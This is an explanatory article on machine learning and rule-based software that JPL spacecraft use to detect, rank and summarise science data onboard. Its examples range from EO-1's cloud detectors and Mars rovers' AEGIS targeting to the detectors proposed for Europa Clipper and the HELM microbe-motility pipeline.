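# Machine learning for onboard science at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory

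## Why should a spacecraft analyse its own data, and who at JPL works on this?

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, California, which the California Institute of Technology manages for NASA, builds and operates many of the agency's robotic spacecraft. For more than two decades, some of its researchers have written software that examines an instrument's data on the spacecraft. JPL calls this flight software onboard science instrument autonomy (OSIA). It evaluates, summarises and ranks observations before downlink, the transmission of data to Earth. Its main use is data triage, deciding which observations to send first, send later, shorten or drop.

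Some of this software contains learned components, which engineers fit to example data. Much of the rest consists of rules that a person wrote and tuned by hand, such as reporting any pressure drop above a set size. This difference affects how much engineers can trust the software. They can read a rule and work out when it will fire, but a learned component works well only if its examples match the conditions the spacecraft encounters.

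### The downlink limit

A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels, so a spacecraft's data rate falls steeply in the outer solar system. *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* (Wronkiewicz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that planners expected a proposed lander on Jupiter's moon Europa to transmit at about 48 kilobits per second, and one on Saturn's moon Enceladus at about 34. Both rates are lower than the 56 kilobits per second that a dial-up modem could reach.

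Modern laboratory instruments produce far more data. JPL's Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor, a prototype set of instruments for finding microbes in water from an icy moon, includes a holographic microscope that films particles drifting through a small chamber. A typical video takes up 1,258 megabytes. Sending it would take about 58 hours of continuous transmission at 48 kilobits per second, or 82 hours at 34 kilobits per second. The designers of the Enceladus mission planned to collect about one gigabyte of raw data during the entire 176-day primary science phase, which is less than one such video.

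No lander could transmit for 58 hours without a break anyway, because it would have to share the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large antennas for communicating with distant spacecraft. *Audit of NASA's Deep Space Network* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2023) found that nearly 60 missions depended on the network and that it was already oversubscribed. The auditors expected demand to exceed the available hours by about 50% by the 2030s. NASA has since added a 34-metre antenna in California (NASA, 2026), but *NASA expands Deep Space Network with giant new dish in California desert* (Howell, 2026) still described the network as increasingly strained, partly because of the Artemis Moon programme.

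Compression falls well short of solving this problem. Lossless compression, which allows exact recovery of the original, shrinks the typical holographic video only from 1,258 to 1,095 megabytes, saving about seven of the 58 hours. Lossy methods like those used for JPEG images and MP4 videos discard detail, and can shrink files by a factor of 10 to 50 before the damage becomes apparent. But their designers wanted to hide the loss from human viewers, not preserve measurements, and the artefacts can distort a scientific result well before a viewer would notice them.

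Wronkiewicz and colleagues estimate that a full set of life-detection instruments could generate 10,000 times more raw data than the mission carrying them could send back to Earth. They expect laser communication to raise transmission rates by a factor of 40 at most. Even if scientists accepted the damage to the data from fifty-fold compression, combining the two would give a factor of 2,000, leaving five times more data than the mission could send.

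Missions have mostly collected only about as much data as they can send to Earth. HiRISE, the high-resolution camera on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, returned images covering only 3–4% of the planet's surface between 2006 and 2022. Such limited coverage is tolerable when any good image is useful, but it works badly when scientists are looking for something rare.

Suppose, for illustration, that one water sample in a hundred contains a recognisable microbe. The Enceladus plan allows up to seven observations with most of its life-detection instruments. The probability that at least one of seven independent samples contains a microbe is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7%. A thousand samples would include about ten with microbes on average. Even after finding one, scientists would need many more observations to learn what the background looks like and to rule out lifeless explanations. Onboard analysis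 removes the need to send the data from every sample to Earth, although power, heat and storage still limit how much an instrument can observe.

Distance also delays any response from Earth. A radio signal takes more than half an hour to reach Earth from Jupiter and more than an hour from Saturn, and the reply takes as long again. People must also look at the data and agree on a response. Azari, Biersteker and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Machine Learning for Planetary Science*, note that scientists may have as little as five hours to choose the next commands. But a dust devil can pass over a lander's pressure sensor in well under a minute, and nobody can schedule one in advance, so the spacecraft has to start any reaction itself.

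### What the software does

The first of these jobs is summarising, which replaces a raw observation with a much smaller description of its contents. A microscope video might become a table of each particle's path, size and speed. This can shrink the data by several orders of magnitude, far more than general compression can, because the programmers know what the scientists intend to measure. However, anything outside the description is lost unless the spacecraft also sends some of the raw data.

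Ranking orders observations without changing them. JPL's current software for this is SYNOPSIS. *A Flight-Ready Software Platform for Deploying Science Autonomy Onboard Spacecraft* (Wronkiewicz, Doran and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated tests of it on data from the Curiosity rover on Mars. Each observation has a utility estimate, a single number for its expected value to the science team, and a diversity descriptor, a list of numbers for comparing it with other observations. Operators choose how much weight to give each, because ranking by utility alone could fill the downlink with near-copies of one good find, while ranking by diversity alone would promote unusual observations even if they were useless.

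Scientists can add rules that connect instruments, for example to raise the rank of a water sample when both a microscope and a chemical analyser detect possible signs of life. They can also cap the volume of data from any one instrument. All of this ranking logic is set by hand, but the scores it uses may come from a learned component or a simple formula. SYNOPSIS handles both in the same way.

Event detection means recognising a known kind of phenomenon, such as an eruption, a dust devil or a plume. Novelty detection means flagging unusual data without a description of what to look for. In a 2017 JPL release, Kiri Wagstaff, then a principal data scientist in JPL's machine learning group, explained that where scientists already know a place well, they can build a model of what is normal there before launch. In a new environment, she said, the spacecraft would have to build that model from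 its own observations so that it could pick out things nobody had anticipated.

Either kind of detection can also trigger follow-up, such as switching on a camera or taking a second measurement while the event lasts. A false alarm in triage wastes some downlink, and one that triggers follow-up also uses power and observing time.

A detector's precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and its recall is the share of the real cases that it finds. For example, a rover might take 1,000 images, 20 of which show a dust devil. If its detector flags 25 images and 15 of those contain one, precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%, and recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%. A more sensitive detector might flag 100 images and catch 18 of the 20, which would raise recall to 90% but lower precision to 18%.

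The better setting depends on how much data the rover can send. If it can send 25 images, the stricter setting delivers 15 dust devils, whereas 25 images chosen at random would have only about a 40% chance of including even one. For this reason, Azari and colleagues remark that even imperfect algorithms raise the share of valuable observations in the downlink. Recall is harder to check in flight, because nobody on Earth can count the events in images that never arrived. It is harder still to check for novelty detection, because no one can list every possible surprise in advance.

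### The two groups at JPL

Most of the work on OSIA comes from JPL's Machine Learning and Instrument Autonomy group. JPL says the group aims to develop machine learning and related tools for robotic exploration and science, and to bring them into use. This includes a good deal of work on the ground. For example, in 2025 the group's Jake Lee and colleagues published SpecTf, a learned model that marks clouds in data from EMIT, a NASA instrument that maps minerals in dusty regions.

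Lukas Mandrake joined the group in 2002 and supervised it from 2017 to 2023. He did much to promote onboard science instrument autonomy (OSIA) as a field of its own, and in a slide with that title he presented it as a new trade-off between computing and bandwidth. According to JPL, he now manages an Earth data science programme. Mark Wronkiewicz leads the group's SYNOPSIS project and its work on dust devils, and Gary Doran and Jack Lightholder are among his regular co-authors. A JPL page from about 2023 lists Umaa Rebbapragada, who works mainly on processing mission data, as a technical group lead.

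The group uses both kinds of software in VERSA, its dust devil project for small Mars landers that cannot run every instrument all the time. A low-power pressure sensor stays on, and when its readings suggest an approaching vortex, the software can wake the cameras or wind sensors. The team built four versions using pressure data from the Perseverance rover. Two are statistical. They fit a bell curve to the normal variation in pressure and raise an alert when a reading falls outside a threshold chosen by a person. The other two are neural networks trained on pressure records to detect whether a moment falls inside a vortex.

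JPL reports that the algorithms catch early signs of more than 85% of dust devils when the threshold keeps a quarter of the original data, and more than 55% when it keeps a twentieth. Keeping the same amounts of data at random would catch roughly 25% and 5%, so the relative gain is larger when less data is kept. These figures cover the four versions together and do not show whether the neural networks perform better than the simpler statistics.

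Scientists have to set such thresholds, and JPL's *DECISION* (2024), a tool from a project led by Lightholder, helps them configure an onboard algorithm to do what they want.

JPL also has a separate Artificial Intelligence group, supervised by Steve Chien and Tiago Vaquero. In late 2025 JPL also listed a technical lead, Juan Delfa Victoria, and 19 other members. The group specialises in onboard planners, software that schedules a spacecraft's activities using an explicit model of time, power and other constraints. JPL credits it with CASPER, which keeps repairing a plan as circumstances change, and with work on an onboard scheduler for Perseverance. Roughly, a detector identifies something interesting, and a planner determines whether the spacecraft has the time and energy to respond.

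The groups have built many detectors together. *Cloud Filtering and Novelty Detection using Onboard Machine Learning* (Wagstaff, Altinok and colleagues, 2017) describes two cloud detectors and a novelty detector that the team put on an Earth-observing satellite. The team included Chien and two others from the Artificial Intelligence group. AEGIS, which picks rock targets for instruments on Mars rovers, has moved between the groups. Tara Estlin led it while she supervised the machine learning group (The Planetary Society, *Tara Estlin*), and the Artificial Intelligence group lists it as a current project.

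JPL has shrunk quickly. It laid off about 530 staff in February 2024 and another 325 that November, according to Physics World's *NASA’s Jet Propulsion Lab lays off a further 10% of staff* (2025). In October 2025 it cut about 550 more, roughly 11% of the workforce. *JPL Workforce Decimated* (Eos, 2025) reported losses across technical, business and support areas, but these categories are too broad to show how either group was affected. The machine learning group was still posting news in February 2026, when it announced that it had finished gathering papers for a journal collection on data science.

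Wronkiewicz and colleagues write that OSIA "cannot and should not claim to reach scientific conclusions". Its purpose is to help the science team see the right data sooner. *Science Autonomy using Machine Learning for Astrobiology* (Da Poian, Theiling and colleagues, 2025), a white paper that Mandrake co-wrote, also leaves the final interpretation of signs of life to people. Operators can therefore use commands to override SYNOPSIS's ranking and move any observation to the front or back of the queue.

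Scientists interpret the evidence, but the software still strongly affects which evidence they receive. If a ranking put every unfamiliar kind of cell last, the scientists might never receive one, and they could hardly request an observation they did not know about. Wronkiewicz and colleagues try to guard against this by requiring each summary to combine several extractions from the same observation, made by unrelated methods with different assumptions. Some of the raw data should accompany each summary. The spacecraft should also send enough information about the observations it holds back for scientists to request them manually, and those requests go to the front of the queue.

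## Which onboard detectors have flown, and how well did they work?

JPL tested many of its detectors on Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a satellite NASA launched in 2000. Its main instrument, Hyperion, recorded each point on the ground in 220 wavelength bands. JPL uploaded a series of programs to analyse those data on board. A detection could move an image up the downlink queue, prompt another image on the next pass, or alert other spacecraft.

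The early detectors for volcanic heat and floods used rules with bands and thresholds chosen by experts. According to JPL (2025), its Artificial Intelligence group first flew machine learning in 2004, on this satellite. For snow and ice, the team wrote one classifier by hand and derived three more from labelled examples. It then uploaded the two that did best in tests: the handwritten one and a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between classes. A second support vector machine looked for faint traces of sulfur on glaciers, as a stand-in for possible signs of life on Europa.

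### The last three detectors on EO-1

From November 2016 to March 2017, Wagstaff and colleagues ran their two cloud detectors and their novelty detector on the satellite. Its 12 MHz processor had no floating-point hardware, so it had to emulate floating-point calculations, which was slow. Each program could use only three of Hyperion's bands.

The first cloud detector was a random decision forest. A decision tree labels a pixel by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the brightness of that pixel and its neighbours. A forest combines several trees, each trained on a slightly different set of examples. Given the memory available, the best forest had only two trees with nine nodes each, and it examined a block of 5 × 5 pixels. It learned from four images in which people had marked pixels as cloudy or clear. The team could later train a new forest on the ground and upload it without changing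 the onboard program.

The second, Bayesian thresholding, is also partly learned, although the result looks like a handwritten rule. Clouds are brighter than most ground at certain wavelengths, and the algorithm used 11 labelled images to find the brightness in each band that best separates cloud from ground. The team then raised these thresholds slightly by hand to reduce false detections, because dropping good data is worse than keeping a cloudy image.

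The novelty detector needed no training. It gives each pixel a salience score, which measures how much the pixel differs from its surroundings:

S(p) = (1/M) × Σᵢ |p − i| × P(i)

Here p is the pixel's brightness, i runs over the brightness levels in a window around it, and P(i) is the number of pixels in the window at level i. M is a scaling factor based on the highest score the window allows. It is the same for every pixel in a given window, so it does not affect how they rank by score.

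Suppose a window holds ten pixels, nine with a brightness of 20 and one with a brightness of 100. Before scaling, the bright pixel scores 9 × 80 = 720, and each dark pixel scores 1 × 80 = 80. A single dark pixel among nine bright ones would also score 720, because the formula measures how much a pixel differs from the others. If five pixels were bright and five dark, all ten would score 400. If a bright object filled the window, every pixel would score zero. The window size therefore determines what size of feature stands out, and the team chose a setting of 31 pixels to favour medium-sized features.

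| Detector | What sets its behaviour | Ground tests, by pixel | Flight results, by scene | Average run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision forest | Learned from 4 labelled images | Precision 94.9%, recall 77.2% | Found cloud in 6 of 8 cloudy scenes, with 2 false alarms | 52 minutes |
| Bayesian thresholds | Learned from 11 labelled images, then raised by hand | Precision 90.6%, recall 65.8% | Found cloud in 2 of 3 cloudy scenes, with no false alarms | 18 minutes |
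| Salience | Fixed formula | No accuracy figure | 19 results, with no accuracy figure | 160 minutes |

The forest ran 22 times, but data gaps or corruption spoiled three of the results. The two cloudy scenes it missed had very thin cloud or poor light. Bright surface deposits or snow caused both false alarms.

The numbers are too few and too different in kind to establish Wagstaff and colleagues' claim that performance in flight was similar to or better than in ground testing. The ground figures are based on pixels, and the flight figures on whole scenes. A detector could miss many of a cloud's pixels and still be scored as correct for finding cloud in the scene, so the forest's 75% success rate in flight is not comparable with its 77.2% recall on the ground.

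Eight cloudy scenes are also a very small sample. The forest detected cloud in six of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 93%, so its true detection rate could be below half or over 90%. The threshold method's two out of three gives an interval of about 21% to 94%. The flights did show that a small learned classifier could run on a very slow processor and correctly classify most of a varied set of scenes.

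Salience is harder to assess because nobody had defined what it should find. Mountains, channels, streambeds, buildings and cloud edges received high scores. The half-bright window above shows why cloud edges score well, even though they are of little interest to someone studying the ground.

The run times also limited what EO-1 could do with a detection. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.5 kilometres per second, so it would cover roughly 8,100 kilometres in the 18 minutes that the fastest detector needed. EO-1 could still reorder the downlink or plan another image on a later pass, but it could not redirect the camera in time on the same pass. The team recommended using one band for salience, which would cut its run time to about 53 minutes with no significant difference in the results.

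The forest software and the salience method had both already flown on IPEX, a CubeSat (a small, standardised satellite). The trained forest assessed image quality, for example by identifying cloudy regions to leave out of the downlink. The salience method picked out small lakes in Tibet without having been trained to find them. To the team's knowledge, this was the first use of a salience method on a spacecraft.

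### Dust devils and rocks on Mars

NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, carried software for detecting clouds and dust devils. The rovers could take images for hours and send only those that contained an active dust devil. *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer* (Estlin, Gaines and colleagues, 2014) explains that the software compares successive images to look for areas where something has moved. The comparison is a hand-set rule and needs no training examples of dust devils.

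The rock-targeting software AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) first aimed one of the Opportunity rover's cameras in 2010. Since May 2016 it has selected targets for Curiosity's ChemCam, an instrument that fires a laser at a rock up to seven metres away and identifies the chemical elements in the glowing vapour. ChemCam measures a spot less than a millimetre across, so the rover has to aim it carefully.

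Operators on Earth normally choose targets for the Curiosity rover's laser from images. After a drive, several hours of daylight may remain, but the operators have not yet seen the rover's new surroundings. Before AEGIS, they sometimes used this time to fire the laser at a preset angle. In JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017), Raymond Francis, the lead system engineer for AEGIS on Curiosity, says half of these shots hit soil.

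AEGIS starts with an image from the rover's navigation camera. An algorithm called Rockster finds sharp changes in brightness, links them into edges, closes small gaps and keeps the outlines that enclose something, which is usually a rock. AEGIS then measures each outlined object's size, brightness, shape, orientation and distance. It removes those that are too small or out of range and ranks the others by a weighted sum:

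f = β₁α₁x₁ + β₂α₂x₂ + … + βₙαₙxₙ

Each x is a measured property, such as size. Scientists set α to +1 to favour high values or −1 to favour low ones, and set β between 0 and 1 to reflect the property's importance.

Suppose size and brightness both run from 0 to 1. Rock A has size 0.8 and brightness 0.4, and rock B has size 0.5 and brightness 0.9. If scientists prefer large rocks and weight size at 1 and brightness at 0.5, A ranks higher, with a score of 1.0 to B's 0.95. If they swap the weights, B ranks higher, with 1.15 to A's 0.8. The team can change these settings every time it runs AEGIS.

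None of this targeting software is learned from data. Estlin and colleagues also planned to include TextureCam, the decision-forest software that flew on IPEX and EO-1, but only if the rover had enough memory to spare. Francis and Estlin (2018), in *Automating Science on Mars*, name only Rockster as the target finder on Opportunity and Curiosity, and the AEGIS team names only Rockster on Perseverance in a 2024 account. The targeting described in these accounts as in use on Mars consists of handwritten image processing and weights that scientists choose, although JPL calls AEGIS artificial intelligence.

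AEGIS has worked well on Curiosity. JPL reports that in its first year there, it selected the kind of material the scientists wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected from blind targeting. Over its first four years the rate was above 86%, against less than 20% for blind targeting. Like precision, these rates measure how often a chosen target was of the right kind, not how many good targets AEGIS missed.

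AEGIS also increased the amount of data collected. Widely repeated figures say ChemCam went from 256 to 327 per day, but reports differ on the unit. Some news coverage treats the figures as targets, while *NASA’s Mars rover is really good at laser-blasting rocks without human input* (2017) gives the unit as laser firings. It also reports that ChemCam had fired more than 440,000 times at about 1,500 targets since August 2012. This works out to about 290 firings per target and 250 per sol, so the figures can only be firings. The increase of 71 firings per day is 28%, or roughly one extra target every four days.

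JPL now reports a rise from 255 to 311 shots per sol and calls it 25%, though it is 22%. Before-and-after comparisons like this also include the effects of any other changes in how the team used the rover. A rough calculation suggests that AEGIS could account for most of the increase. JPL counted 54 uses in about the first eleven months. If each use produced one target with a typical number of shots, AEGIS would have added about 16,000 shots, or close to 50 per sol.

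A second mode corrects small pointing errors when people have already chosen a target, such as a mineral vein a few millimetres wide. The team used it only twice in the first year. Francis and Estlin report that every run up to March 2018 improved on the aim commanded from Earth.

### AEGIS on Perseverance

Perseverance has used AEGIS since 2022 to aim SuperCam, ChemCam's successor. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2.44-kilometre drive over 83 sols, during which the team included AEGIS in 45 of its 48 sets of commands. AEGIS chose 56 of the 112 targets that SuperCam's laser measured in that time, and people chose the rest. By 11 May 2026, JPL had counted 293 AEGIS targets on Perseverance and 596 on Curiosity.

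These figures show how much the scientists rely on AEGIS, but Francis and colleagues do not give a success rate to compare with Curiosity's. They do describe its failures. The standard settings favour pale bedrock, and where rocks are few, small or dark, AEGIS sometimes selects the pale soil between them. This seems to happen more often on rough-looking soil, perhaps because Rockster finds more edges there. Once, the rover stopped on a slope with the Sun in the camera's view, and AEGIS rejected the few targets it found because it could not measure their distance reliably. The team could trace each failure to a particular step and, in the last case, avoid a repeat by pointing the camera away from the west.

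When AEGIS picks a poor target, little is usually lost, because SuperCam still measures soil, which scientists sometimes want anyway. But the laser, which can turn rock into plasma, could damage the rover, and sunlight can harm the instrument. AEGIS therefore excludes targets that would require aiming at the rover or too near the Sun, and the rover's own software checks every command again. As of 2026, no AEGIS command on Perseverance had triggered the rover's own protections.

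Measurements of AEGIS targets have sometimes changed the scientists' plans. On Curiosity's sol 1612, AEGIS selected a rock with the highest chlorine concentration ChemCam had ever measured, and the team followed up. On Perseverance, measurements of AEGIS targets once showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the team was looking for, so the rover moved on without spending time on a sample.

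But AEGIS found the chlorine by luck, because it ranks rocks by their appearance and cannot detect their composition. It also doesn't favor unfamiliar rocks. *Novelty-Driven Onboard Targeting for Mars Rovers* (Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues, 2020) reports a test on the ground of whether other ranking methods could. The test used archived Curiosity images from 28 sols, each with at least one target that Francis judged novel, such as an unusual vein or texture. Each method chose two targets per sol, but some sols had only one novel target, so the highest possible score was 54 novel targets.

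AEGIS found 23, and random choice averaged 14.5. The best method, an Isolation Forest, found 34. It repeatedly splits the targets at random values of their measured properties, such as size or brightness, and treats a target as unusual if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the others. It learns what normal terrain looks like from targets the rover saw on earlier sols. Four other methods reached 32 or 33 with their best settings, so the test gives little reason to prefer one over another. It does suggest that ranking by novelty finds more surprises, as one expert defined them, than ranking by preset goals.

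### Pointing a satellite around clouds

JPL's most recent test began in July 2025, when its Artificial Intelligence group started testing Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6, a commercial CubeSat about the size of a briefcase. According to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025), clouds can block the view of a satellite's optical instruments as much as two-thirds of the time. Dynamic Targeting examines the ground about 500 kilometres ahead and chooses where to point before the satellite arrives.

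CogniSAT-6 has only one camera, so it first tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees to take a look-ahead image. As it swings back to look down, a neural network trained on cloud images marks the cloudy pixels. The software then follows hand-set steps to average the cloud along the direction of flight, find the strip with the least, and look up the sideways tilt needed to photograph it. Engineers calculate those tilts in advance and allow for the Earth's rotation, which can move the ground up to 42 kilometres in 90 seconds. The satellite has 60 to 90 seconds for the whole sequence and only six for the image analysis.

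The first cloud detectors combined several colour bands, but at a steep viewing angle the bands no longer lined up. The team built a new detector that used a single black-and-white band, and it worked adequately. A learned component can therefore perform poorly even on a familiar target if the instrument views it in a way the designers did not anticipate.

JPL describes the Dynamic Targeting test as the first time a satellite had looked ahead, analysed the images with onboard AI and decided where to point. Looking ahead was not new, as JPL also lists earlier work on GOSAT-2, a Japanese satellite that uses a forward-looking camera to avoid cloud. The team had completed eight flight tests by 29 August 2025, and JPL (2025) dates the demonstration to July through September. The tests showed that the satellite could complete these steps in time. JPL called cloud avoidance proven in its announcement,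 but did not compare the share of clear images with and without Dynamic Targeting, which would show how much the method helps. JPL planned to look for storms next, and then for wildfires and volcanic eruptions.

EMIT, which maps minerals from the International Space Station, also screens for cloud in orbit. JPL traces the screening method to 2014 work by David Thompson and colleagues, which was also the basis for EO-1's Bayesian thresholds. SpecTf, a newer EMIT cloud detector by Jake Lee and colleagues, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. It runs on the ground, on data EMIT has already sent, so it can help scientists discard cloudy pixels but cannot reduce the amount of data EMIT transmits.

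## How would a probe at an icy moon find something nobody has seen before?

The teams that built the detectors for EO-1 and the Mars rovers could tune them on images of the kind of terrain they would be used on. The instruments on a probe bound for an icy moon have not yet returned any data from there. JPL has developed two main designs for this situation. The detectors proposed for Europa Clipper, a NASA spacecraft that will fly past Europa dozens of times, mostly flag departures from an expected background. The main detector for the Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor, the prototype described earlier, looks for one broad sign of life, particles that swim.

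### Heat and plumes at Europa

*Enabling Onboard Detection of Events of Scientific Interest for the Europa Clipper* (Wagstaff, Doran and colleagues, 2019) describes a plan for 46 flybys, one about every two weeks. After each flyby, the spacecraft would spend about ten days sending its data to Earth. If the data showing a hot spot arrived at the end of that period, scientists would have little time to plan for other instruments to observe it on the next flyby. Onboard detectors would move such data to the front of the queue. They had to run on a processor with a top speed of 200 MHz, which ruled out deep neural networks.

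The heat detector is a hand-set rule that converts each pixel of an infrared image to an approximate temperature and flags any pixel above 140 kelvin (−133 °C). The infrared camera had no data from Europa, so the team simulated 5,000 observations by adding circular warm patches of random size and temperature, and then noise, to a model of the moon's surface temperature. Some of the cracks on Enceladus that vent water reach about 170 kelvin. The rule could detect a patch that warm even if it filled a fifth of a pixel, or about 40 square kilometres from 50,000 kilometres away. The Galileo spacecraft, which studied Jupiter and its moons from 1995 to 2003, could have missed hot spots of up to 100 square kilometres.

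The simulation produced no false alarms because the team had chosen the threshold to guarantee this. In *Assessing the Susceptibility of Europa Clipper Onboard Thermal Anomaly Detection to Radiation*, Doran, Wagstaff and colleagues explain that 140 K is three standard deviations above any background temperature in the model. If sunlight warms some of Europa's ice more than the model predicts, the detector will flag ordinary ground. Doran and colleagues also ran the detector on 100,000 simulated observations while flipping random bits in the computer's memory, as Jupiter's radiation might. The detector tolerated errors at about 100 million times the expected rate.

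The plume detector also uses hand-set rules. It finds sharp edges in an image, fits circles to small random sets of edge points, and keeps the circle that matches the most points, which should be the edge of the moon. It then searches a ring around the moon, from 101% to 120% of the moon's radius, because a plume lit by the Sun shows up there against dark space. It divides the ring into 1,024 sectors and flags any whose average brightness exceeds a threshold, which it sets for each image according to how much brightness varies around the ring.

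Wagstaff and colleagues tested this on 308 images that earlier spacecraft had taken of Europa and other bodies. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen image with a plume a higher score than a randomly chosen image without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The adaptive threshold reached 0.77, and a fixed brightness threshold reached 0.52.

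Some of that gap probably arises because the images came from several cameras with different brightness scales, which put the fixed threshold at a disadvantage it might not have with Clipper's own cameras. The mix of images could also have distorted the 0.77. All 40 images of Enceladus contained plumes and none of the 123 images of Mercury did, so any difference between those two sets could have raised or lowered the score. None of the 22 images of Europa contained plumes. The test therefore gives only a rough idea of how well the method would find a plume on Europa.

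In one image of Jupiter's moon Io, the software mistakenly fitted its circle to a bright block of faulty pixels. In an image that showed a plume from Enceladus but not the moon itself, it fitted a circle to stray pixels. The team concluded that it should run the detector only on images that show enough of the moon's edge.

### Searching for unusual minerals

The team also wanted to use Clipper's imaging spectrometer, MISE, to find surface material that nobody had predicted. MISE records a spectrum, the brightness at hundreds of wavelengths, for every pixel. Its files are so large that the team expected to send only three to eight per flyby, so choosing the right ones matters a great deal.

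They tried two novelty detectors, RX and DEMUD. Neither learns from examples that people have labelled. Both fit a statistical description to the data they are examining, much as the salience score on EO-1 compared a pixel with its surroundings. RX (named after its inventors, Reed and Xiaoli) scores each pixel by how far its spectrum lies from the average, relative to how much the pixels normally vary:

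A(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the pixel's spectrum, written as a list of numbers, and μ is the average spectrum of the scene. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the values at each wavelength vary and which wavelengths vary together. Suppose there are only two wavelengths, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A pixel 10 units above average at the first wavelength scores 10²/10² = 1. A pixel 5 units above average at the second scores 5²/1² = 25, because a difference of that size is much rarer there.

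DEMUD builds a model of the pixels it has already selected and looks for the one that the model describes worst:

A(x) = ‖x − (UUᵀ(x − μ) + μ)‖

U contains the main patterns of variation among the earlier selections, and the part in brackets is the best copy of the pixel x those patterns can produce. The score is the size of the difference between x and its copy. DEMUD updates U after each selection, so a second pixel of the same odd material scores low. RX would keep giving high scores to every pixel in a small patch of that material.

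DEMUD can also show which wavelengths its model failed to reproduce, which helps a scientist judge why a pixel stood out. In *Spectral Anomaly Detection for the Mapping Imaging Spectrometer for Europa (MISE)*, Wagstaff, Blaney and colleagues used DEMUD to find an unusual spot in Galileo's data from Europa. It also selected faulty data, including a vertical stripe in the image, so a person had to check each result.

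To measure how well the detectors worked, the 2019 team added mineral spectra to a Galileo observation of Europa. They chose a pixel at random and mixed its spectrum with a laboratory spectrum of one mineral, in proportions up to 100%. Each detector then ranked all the pixels from most to least unusual, with the top pixel at rank 0. For comparison, the team used a matched filter, which is given the mineral's spectrum to search for. The table gives the average rank of the altered pixel for seven of the 12 minerals. Choosing pixels at random gave an average rank of 317.

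| Mineral | Contains water? | RX | DEMUD | Matched filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur | No | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Olivine | No | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Hyalite | Yes | 6.1 | 6.6 | 0.1 |
| Epsomite | Yes | 58.5 | 64.5 | 3.9 |
| Chromite | No | 66.2 | 92.2 | 5.7 |
| Opal | Yes | 256.6 | 197.1 | 32.3 |
| Ulexite | Yes | 282.6 | 391.1 | 33.9 |

Both detectors found sulfur almost at once. DEMUD did worse than random choice at finding ulexite. Ulexite's spectrum resembles the average spectrum of the Europa data, so adding a little of it to a pixel could make that pixel look more ordinary. The matched filter ranked ulexite far higher, at 34th on average, so the data contained usable evidence of the mineral.

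The hardest minerals to find were hydrated, meaning that they contain water, because Europa's surface is mostly water ice. Exceptions included hyalite, which is hydrated but was easy to find, and chromite, which isn't hydrated but was harder to find than epsomite, a hydrated salt. But hydrated salts are among the materials that scientists most want to find on Europa, and a novelty detector measures only how unusual a material is, regardless of its importance. A mission would need matched filters for minerals that scientists already want to find, and could use novelty detection for the rest.

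RX beat DEMUD on 10 of the 12 minerals. However, each trial contained only one planted pixel, so DEMUD's ability to avoid repeats gave it no advantage. The test also covered only wavelengths from about 2.1 to 2.7 micrometres, while MISE covers 0.8 to 5. The wider range might separate some minerals from the ice more clearly.

### What happened to the Clipper proposal

In 2020 the team tested three detectors on a processor similar to Clipper's. *Responsive Onboard Science for the Europa Clipper Mission*, by Doran, Wagstaff and colleagues, reports that the heat detector needed little time or memory. A newer detector, which looks for changes in the charged particles around the spacecraft, could keep up with its instrument. But the team estimated that RX would take about 35 minutes to process one full MISE observation, and radiation at the level expected near Europa could corrupt its results.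 The team concluded that RX needed more work and said it would look for ways to get the detectors into the mission's flight software.

It is not clear that they succeeded. Clipper launched in October 2024, and JPL's *Instrument Autonomy* page appears to list the work among its past projects. NASA could in principle still add the detectors, since Clipper will not reach Jupiter until 2030 and JPL uploaded detectors to EO-1 long after its launch.

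### Looking for things that swim

The Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor's designers could not predict the chemistry of alien life, but they reasoned that microbes anywhere might benefit from moving towards food or away from danger. On Earth, self-propelled movement, or motility, has evolved independently many times. A program called HELM (Holographic Examination for Lifelike Motility) searches for this movement in videos from the surveyor's holographic microscope.

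A standard video lasts 20 seconds and has 300 frames. Each frame is a hologram that records a whole volume of water. In a laboratory, a computer would turn each hologram into sharp images at many depths, but that takes hours per video. HELM instead works on the raw holograms, where only particles near the central plane are in focus. It halves the width and height of each frame and subtracts the median frame, which removes anything that stays still. It then groups neighbouring pixels that differ strongly from the background and treats each large enough group as a particle.

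Next, HELM links the particles into tracks. It matches each one to a nearby particle in the following frame, then joins tracks that broke off when a particle briefly disappeared. People chose this method, but an optimisation program set its parameters by comparing the results with tracks marked by hand.

HELM describes each track with 23 numbers, including speed, acceleration and changes of direction. One of these, sinuosity, is the length of the path divided by the distance between its ends. A particle that drifts in a straight line has a sinuosity of 1, and one that travels 300 pixels but ends 100 pixels from its start has a sinuosity of 3. Other numbers describe the particle relative to everything else in the video, because a particle moving against the current is more likely to be swimming.

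A learned classifier uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the particle is moving under its own power. Wronkiewicz and colleagues compared three types using 778 hand-labelled tracks, 213 of which showed motility. A random forest, the type of classifier that detected clouds on EO-1, had the highest AUC, 0.92. Gradient-boosted trees, which are built one after another to correct earlier errors, reached 0.88, and a support vector machine reached 0.86. The team chose the random forest for further analysis.

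Finally, HELM prepares a summary for Earth. It contains the tracks, small full-resolution crops of the particles, and an image that uses colour to show when each pixel changed most. For laboratory videos, the smallest version of the summary averaged 0.67 megabytes, compared with 1,258 for the raw video, making it about 1,900 times smaller. At a Europa lander's planned data rate, it would take under two minutes to send instead of 58 hours. A version with more crops was about 880 times smaller than the raw video, short of the team's target of 1,000.

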